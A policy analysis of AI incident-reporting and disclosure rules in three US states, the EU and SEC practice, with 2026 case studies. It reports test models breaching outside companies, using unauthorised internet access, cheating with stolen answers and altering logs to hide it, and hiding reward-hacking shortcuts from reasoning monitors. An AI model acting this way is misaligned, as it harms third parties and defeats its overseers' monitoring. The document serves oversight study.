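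A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

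If spies copy a frontier model's weights and no one is known to have been hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to any of the three states, even to emergency officials. But if the developer is a listed company and judges the theft material, it must tell investors within four business days under Item 1.05.

Only the deception trigger covers a near miss, and several of its conditions are hard to judge. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, without the kind of investigation a report is supposed to prompt. They doubt the definition covers even the July 2026 incident in which models OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed.

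This seems right for stolen weights, because the thieves could use the model to cause harm months later, when it would be too late to warn anyone. A broader definition would produce more reports of minor events, as happened with Item 1.05 in early 2024. But that matters less when the reports are confidential, because officials can ask the developer for more information and investors aren't trying to interpret each report.

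Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the state's law with a broader reporting requirement, which covered events suggesting a model could cause critical harm, including unauthorised access to its weights and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. New York then amended the law to bring it closer to California's but kept its shorter deadline, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

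The whistleblower section of California's law uses a slightly wider definition. Under it, stealing weights also counts if it causes property damage, and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. But this affects only which employees the law protects, not what developers must report.

### When the clock starts and who sees the report

Suppose an engineer notices on Monday the 1st that a model has tampered with the software that monitors it. By Wednesday the 3rd, the developer has good reason to believe this was a critical safety incident. The developer finishes its investigation on Wednesday the 17th and confirms that it was.

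Illinois gives developers 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the report is due on Saturday the 6th. New York also allows 72 hours, but counts them from either a reasonable belief or "a determination" that an incident has occurred. The natural reading is that the 72 hours start at whichever comes first, but the law isn't explicit, and a developer might argue that it had until the 20th. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the report is due on the 18th if a reasonable belief counts as discovery, or early the following month if only confirmation does.

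In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The reports can be very short. A developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but, unlike a company filing under Item 1.05, doesn't have to. New York's regulator could address this, because the law lets it consider requiring more information after an incident.

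The public can't obtain the reports through freedom of information requests. Each state will instead produce a yearly summary with anonymised, combined information about incidents. California's summaries are due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. Because so few companies train frontier models, officials may struggle to write a summary specific enough to be useful without revealing which company it concerns.

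Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. All three states may pass incident reports to other authorities, but only New York's law expressly allows this for the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because the models developers use internally are often more capable than the ones they sell, and the federal government, which handles national security, may most need to know about them.

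### What developers must publish and who checks it

Large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

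When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it keeps for its own use.

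These frameworks are binding, unlike the descriptions of cyber risk management in Item 1C. A state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, even if the framework honestly described the company's plans when it was published. As with cyber disclosures, companies therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, such as "We involve outside experts where appropriate", to a promise that a state could enforce. Each company also sets its own risk thresholds.

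Developers may redact parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where possible. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

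The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version.

The audit requirement is an improvement on Item 1C, which nobody has to audit. But the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's disclosure requirements and followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

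### The European rules

The EU AI Act (2024) also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach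 of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Theft of a model's weights is a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, so a developer that has signed it would have to report the theft from the earlier example within five days.

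The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and these do cover deployers. An employer that uses such software and identifies a serious incident must inform the supplier and the authorities. But in 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for most such systems, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

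| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
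| What triggers a report | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident, including a single death |
| When the clock starts | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | No fixed period in the Act; 2 to 15 days from awareness under the code |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
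| What is published | Frameworks and transparency reports | The same, plus a list of large developers | The same as New York, plus redacted audits | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| Who checks it | State officials; no outside audit | State officials; no outside audit | Independent auditor every year from 2028 | AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
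| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. Such a developer takes in $1 million about every hour, so the American laws will have to rely mostly on developers' concern for their reputations.

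### The federal bills

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a national law that would replace much of this. Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House in July 2026, and its sponsors there are three Republicans and three Democrats. It would require developers to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred.

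The definition in the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same four parts as the state laws, but it drops the words about death and injury from two of them. Any theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control would count. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four triggers therefore require no harm, and that an earlier federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, had allowed 15 days. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", so developers and officials could disagree about whether one had happened.

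The bill would also impose much larger fines for failing to report incidents. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately and carry a fine of up to $1 million, so a developer that hid an incident for 90 days could owe $90 million. Smaller frontier developers could be fined too. The bill's ban on false statements is weaker than those in the state laws, because it covers only transparency reports and applies only if the developer knew the statement was false.

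Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate and report to the government at least every six months.

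The bill treats safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whether they do is a more important question than whether a company passes a compliance audit. But there is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, another sponsor, says the bill would stop states from requiring AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal law. States could still regulate deployers.

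The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. Smith thinks the November midterm elections could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

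Rep. Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in June 2026 without co-sponsors. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, as well as security breaches and safety incidents, to the Commerce Department, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. A developer might then have to report that a model could carry out advanced cyberattacks even if it had not attacked anyone. The state laws require large developers to summarise such findings only when they release a model or assess the risks of using it internally.

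### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory for frontier developers and place evaluators inside the companies. The government would be able to block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

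Evaluators inside a company could see problems that its managers had missed or preferred not to report, so the government would depend less on the company's own account. The waiting period and the power to block training aren't disclosure rules. Under the state laws, a developer can publish an alarming risk assessment and still release the model if its own framework allows it.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to serve their own interests. Anthropic could afford outside testing more easily than a new competitor could. That is a reason to exempt small developers or subsidise their tests, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

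### What companies would tell investors

Unlike these laws and bills, the AI disclosures that the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended in December 2025 are designed to help investors value a company. Congress created the committee to represent investors' interests. The disclosures would apply to listed companies in every industry, so they would cover many more deployers than developers.

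The committee wanted the SEC to require companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence" and to disclose how, if at all, their boards oversee its use. Companies would also have to report how they are deploying AI and any material effects on their internal operations and customers. The committee did not ask for an AI version of Item 1.05.

A definition would be useful because "AI" can refer to very different systems. If an insurer writes that it "uses AI throughout its business", it could mean the statistical formulas it has used to set prices for 20 years, or a new system that rejects claims without human review. The two pose very different risks to shareholders. The request about boards closely resembles Item 106, and companies could answer it just as generically.

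The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, replied that the agency's existing principles-based rules were sufficient, and warned against adding specific requirements for each new development that affects companies. Those rules already cover some AI problems. A listed company must disclose material AI risks in its risk factors, and CB Financial reported its 2026 incident with an unauthorised AI application under Item 1.05 because customer data was involved. But Item 1.05 wouldn't apply if the insurer's new system wrongly rejected thousands of claims without any unauthorised access to its data or computers. Shareholders might then first learn of the problem from a lawsuit or the next quarterly report.

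## What AI companies have disclosed so far

Listed companies already write about AI in their annual reports, so readers can check Atkins's view that the existing rules are enough. Frontier developers publish much more, partly because California now requires it. In the summer of 2026, AI models attacked or broke into real organisations' systems during tests, which showed how quickly and fully developers and testers disclose their own incidents.

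### AI in the risk factors

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot" in more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies, covering 2020 to 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that weren't about AI, so the counts contain few false hits, though they may miss companies that used other words.

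The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the growth after 2022. No rule specifically required these disclosures, so the general duty to disclose material risks led companies to write about AI, as Atkins would expect.

But companies have little to lose by warning about AI. About 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that even companies that don't depend on AI may see significant risks in it. Legal caution could also explain the gap. The SEC has fined companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing", but a company is unlikely to get into trouble for including an unnecessary warning.

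The warnings were also short. Companies averaged 2.7 sentences on AI risk for 2024, or about six among those that mentioned it. By comparison, Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that the median company had 26 sentences about cybersecurity in its 2024 risk factors.

The researchers read 444 sentences from the warnings of 50 companies. These were the ten largest US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that first mentioned AI in 2024 and only as a risk. Most of the sentences concerned new regulation, lawsuits or competitors that might adopt AI faster. Many companies also warned that criminals could use AI against them.

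None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities or the loss of jobs to AI, even though the sample included Alphabet and Meta, which develop frontier models. The large technology companies tended to blame risks on other people's data or on other people misusing their models, and rarely acknowledged their own part. Meta's statement that "there are significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" could apply to any AI company.

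Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues concluded that boilerplate was common in all three groups, but they didn't measure it, so their study can't show whether AI warnings are more or less specific than cyber disclosures. The reports are also nearly two years old, and companies may have become more forthcoming since.

Suppose an insurer writes, "Our AI systems may produce inaccurate results, which could harm our reputation." Shareholders could have guessed this. The insurer would tell them more by writing, "An AI system now decides 40% of our home insurance claims without human review. In June we rechecked 2,000 claims it had refused and found that 60 refusals were wrong." Shareholders could then estimate that if the system refuses 50,000 claims a year, about 1,500 customers may have grounds to complain or sue. The existing rules would require the insurer to disclose these figures only if it judged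 them material.

The study recommends more specific rules for AI, like those for cybersecurity. The first Item 1C sections suggest that such rules would make companies write more about who oversees AI and how. The SEC would probably get error rates like the insurer's only if it asked for them.

### Safety frameworks and model reports

Frontier developers published safety information before any law required it, but they could publish it late or leave things out. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in spring 2025 but did not publish a report on the model's risks until weeks later. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke promises Google had made to governments at a 2024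 summit in Seoul. Those promises were voluntary, so Google faced no penalty. Under California's law, a delay like this could now bring a fine.

By October 2026 Google was publishing far more. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers whether the model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people, with a section on outside testing for each. Other parts cover attempts to get around the model's safeguards and the risk that Google could lose control of it. One section is about whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly.

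Google's report goes well beyond the summary of catastrophic risks that California requires. But Google chooses the tests and sets the thresholds, so covering every topic doesn't show that the model is safe.

A report can also cover only the tests that exist when the developer writes it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in this reasoning, which could make the monitoring less reliable. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that revealed it didn't exist yet. A developer would need to update its reports after release to include such findings.

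The laws don't require outside testing either. They only require developers to report how much took place, so a developer could comply with California's law by reporting that no outsider had tested its model. In September 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

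Developers also have much freedom in what they promise. Cheng noticed that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals had no goal for alignment (getting models to act reliably as their developers intend). Illinois's auditors might not object to such a gap, since they won't judge whether a framework is good enough.

### Google's account of a training error

Google made one disclosure, about reward hacking, that was much more specific than what companies usually write about their cyber defences. Reward hacking is when a model takes a shortcut to a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to fix a program might rewrite the test so that the broken program passes.

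*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

According to a passage Cheng quotes from the full report, the share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its answers became 26% more common.

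Suppose the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, from 100 to 126.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |

The number of hidden shortcuts would have quadrupled. But a developer who counted only suspicious words in the model's reasoning would have seen that count fall by 61% and might have concluded that the model was behaving better. Counts of reported data breaches can mislead in the same way.

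Google compared the run with a similar one in which the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the run was small and Google didn't use it for any product, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized model. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment on Google's systems.

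The state laws almost certainly didn't require Google to report this error, since it harmed nobody and didn't reveal a catastrophic risk. Shareholders would have little use for the figures. Other developers, however, now know roughly what the mistake looks like and can check their own training for it. Google presented the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

### Anthropic's prospectus

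On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* to sell shares to the public. Like an annual report, this document must list what could harm the company. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the list is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

The length of a company's risk disclosures shows little about how candid they are. The risk factors of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words. US law makes a company liable for important omissions from its S-1, the document it files before going public, even if they were honest mistakes, so adding another warning is an easy way to reduce that risk. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of that company's filing, describes such documents as mostly repetitive boilerplate, with some parts that deserve attention.

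Several passages in Anthropic's SEC filing go well beyond boilerplate. Anthropic disclosed that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). None of the 50 companies in Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' sample had disclosed a dangerous capability. Anthropic also wrote that people "have been" able to get around its safeguards and may do so again. It thus avoided the mistake made by Unisys, which the SEC penalised for describing a known problem as hypothetical.

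Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. As a result, the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This matters to investors because the company's other safety statements depend on those measurements.

Investors can learn from these passages that safeguards have failed, but not how often. They would learn more from the share of attempts that got past the safeguards and whether that share was rising or falling.

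The filing is vaguest about the largest risk. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz objects that the filing mentions this only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Amodei has been more precise elsewhere. According to Nolan, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Lawyers may have influenced the filing's wording, because Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

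Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic counts harm to other people only when it might cost the company money. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti, who runs a public register of harm from AI, wants Anthropic to publish a separate statement of risks to the public.

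This describes the filing fairly, but risk factors exist to inform investors, so the filing is weak evidence that Anthropic was evasive. Such a statement would fit better in the reports Anthropic must make as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says these reports have so far described the company's efforts rather than their results.

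Event studies can't yet show whether the filing contained news for investors, because the shares weren't trading when Anthropic published it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI models had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test and affected outsiders.

| Whose test | When it happened | When the tester noticed | When the public learned |
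|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11–13 (main breach) | July 19–20 | July 16 from the victim, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic | From April | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| UK AI Security Institute | July | July 28 | August 4, with a further study on October 23 |

During the test, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, a few days after it detected the intrusion. By then it had established that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack, but it didn't know whose system it was. It had already reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

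On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by models in an internal test of hacking ability. On July 20, they found evidence linking this activity to the breach and told Hugging Face. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible.

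OpenAI therefore told the public within about a day of making the connection, but it described these findings as preliminary. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that other AI executives were calling for more within days. On July 28, OpenAI added seven bullet points, in which it disclosed that the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services during the incident. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted this update with the victim's much fuller account.

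The most important facts came out in OpenAI's later technical report. OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the breach:

- Around May 26, an internal team noticed models gaining internet access that they weren't supposed to have.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to a run of the same hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, staff discovered that models had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down and fixed the weaknesses it had found, then resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Models reached the internet again the next day.

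OpenAI's July statements mentioned none of this. In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and said the people leading incident response hadn't understood how significant the models' behaviour was. The June alert came more than three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so a company can publish promptly once it understands an incident but still be slow to understand it. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident does little to shorten that delay.

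### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Only California's incident reporting law was in force in July. The breach had not killed or injured anyone, so only the law's provision on models that deceive their developer could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, examined each of that provision's conditions and concluded that the law arguably did not cover the breach.

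The models tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may only have been using every means available to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, outsiders didn't know whether the models had tried to hide this.

The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena thought this exclusion probably didn't apply, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

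The hardest condition to meet was that the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach caused limited financial damage, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the law addresses.

OpenAI's technical report has since disclosed that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so that the evaluator wouldn't notice they had cheated. This strengthens the case that the law applied because it looks much more like deception, although the condition about catastrophic risk is still open to argument. California's officials would have needed the findings of OpenAI's investigation to decide whether OpenAI had to report the incident to them.

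In this case, the voluntary announcement was better than the legal minimum. A report to California would have been due in early August, could have been very short, and would have stayed confidential. Arnold and Llerena note that it could have omitted, for example, how long the breach went undetected and whether similar incidents had come before it. OpenAI eventually disclosed both. But Arnold and Llerena also point out that when disclosure is voluntary, the companies that reveal the most attract the most scrutiny, which gives other companies a reason to say less.

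### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It told the affected organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

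AI models got into three organisations' systems during testing, and two of the organisations didn't know, according to The State of AI. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved, or about one in 23,500 (Willison, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a mistake in the set-up of another company's testing environment, which had left the models connected to the internet.

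No disclosure law could have made Anthropic report these incidents before July, because it didn't know about them. It went looking because OpenAI had published an embarrassing account of its own incident. If OpenAI had filed only a confidential report with California, Anthropic might never have looked, and two of the victims might still not know. This is a strong argument for publishing at least the basic facts of an incident, or for having officials pass them quickly to other developers.

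Anthropic later included these events in its prospectus. It reported that four models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber tests, one more than it had counted in July, and that one of them had accessed an individual's personal information. According to Mills, it told investors that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to escape oversight.

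### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute disclosed an incident from its own testing soon afterwards. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system. They reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found that in ten of them, models had acted against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

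The institute published an incident report on August 4, a week after it detected the problem. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) and other trade press articles covered it the next day. The institute accepted part of the blame because it had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

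The August report established what had happened, and two studies published on October 23 examined why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs went beyond the test's limits. The institute summarised its own investigation in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

In that investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. These findings weaken the reassuring explanation that the model was simply confused about what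 was real.

The institute had no product to protect, so it could more easily publish findings that embarrassed two developers. But it can test a model before release only if the developer cooperates, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about a month after the August report. Whatever Anthropic's reason, an outside tester has little power if a developer can decline the next test.

### What staff and victims can reveal

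Outside evaluators also depend on what a developer's staff are free to tell them. If a researcher tells an evaluator that a model has broken out of a test, the developer might fire the researcher for sharing confidential information.

The developer may have good grounds for dismissing an employee who shared information, because it needs to keep some information private, such as the details of an unfixed security weakness. But staff who see a colleague dismissed for this may tell evaluators less, even if the dismissal was justified.

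When developers prepare incident reports, they may ask outsiders to help investigate. OpenAI asked two organisations to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but those protections may not extend to what employees tell METR, because it is a private organisation.

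The people affected by an incident sometimes reveal it themselves. Police officials in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a murder investigation on July 18, ABC News reported. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. But victims can report only the intrusions they notice, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions.

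## Which cyber findings carry over to AI

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, makes the fullest case for extending the SEC's cyber rule to AI. Its plan suits companies that use AI in their business better than it suits frontier developers, for whom the cyber evidence suggests a different design.

### The argument for copying the cyber rule

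Strauss and colleagues wrote that the cyber rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". In their view, companies now report incidents sooner and more comparably, appear to devote more resources to security, and adapted easily because earlier SEC guidance had prepared them.

The evidence for faster reporting is good, but the rest of this assessment is too generous. Companies still report similar incidents under different headings, the rule's effect on security spending is unknown, and the best-known enforcement cases involved statements made before the rule. SEC staff also wrote to 14 companies about their use of Item 1.05, which suggests that adapting to the rule was not that easy.

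Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to begin with guidance on how its existing rules apply to AI, as it did for cybersecurity in 2011. The SEC would then add an AI item to Form 8-K and an AI section to the annual report, with machine-readable labels so that analysts could compare companies. A company would file under the new item when its use of AI had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, compliance or financial results. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of another company's model on which a product depends. A change to a model would not by itself trigger a report.

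To show that companies disclose too little, researchers collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned business deals or financial results, and few mentioned risks. Of the filings a language model could classify, it rated about two thirds as positive. But companies use Form 8-K largely to announce deals and results, so we would expect mostly good news. The count can't show how many material AI failures companies left out.

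The brief ties reporting to business effects rather than to what a model can do, because investors and courts already understand business effects. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argued more bluntly, in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, that corporate filings should describe AI as a market, not as a runaway superintelligence.

This works well for a bank or an insurer. If a lender's model has mispriced $200 million of loans, shareholders would want to know, and Item 1.05 doesn't apply because there was no intrusion. An AI item would fill that gap, but it would repeat the confusion of early 2024 unless the SEC explained from the start where companies should report failures they had not yet judged material.

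### How frontier developers differ

When Strauss and colleagues wrote, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed, so an AI disclosure item would have covered neither. They blame this gap on the 2012 JOBS Act, which raised the number of shareholders at which a private company must start reporting to the SEC from 500 to 2,000, with a lower limit for investors who aren't wealthy or professional. An investment vehicle counts as one shareholder, so ten vehicles with 300 investors each add only 10 to the count. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind each vehicle.

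Anthropic has since filed to go public, but other developers can still avoid SEC rules by staying private. The SEC is also moving away from wider disclosure. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and applying its full requirements to fewer companies (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Strauss and colleagues argue that less frequent reports would make prompt incident reports more important. UnitedHealth's shareholders, for example, learned the cost of its 2024 attack from quarterly results.

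Even for listed developers, materiality is a poor guide to public danger. Courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability and size. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs the public $500 billion. The public's expected loss is $500 million a year. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $50 million a year, or 0.1% of its value. A lawyer could honestly conclude that the risk is immaterial to investors.

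*Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, is more hopeful. It argues that the SEC's existing principles are broad enough to cover the risk that a failure in one widely used model spreads to the many companies that build on it. That is plausible, because the developer would lose those companies as customers. The principles help less when the victims never bought anything from the developer.

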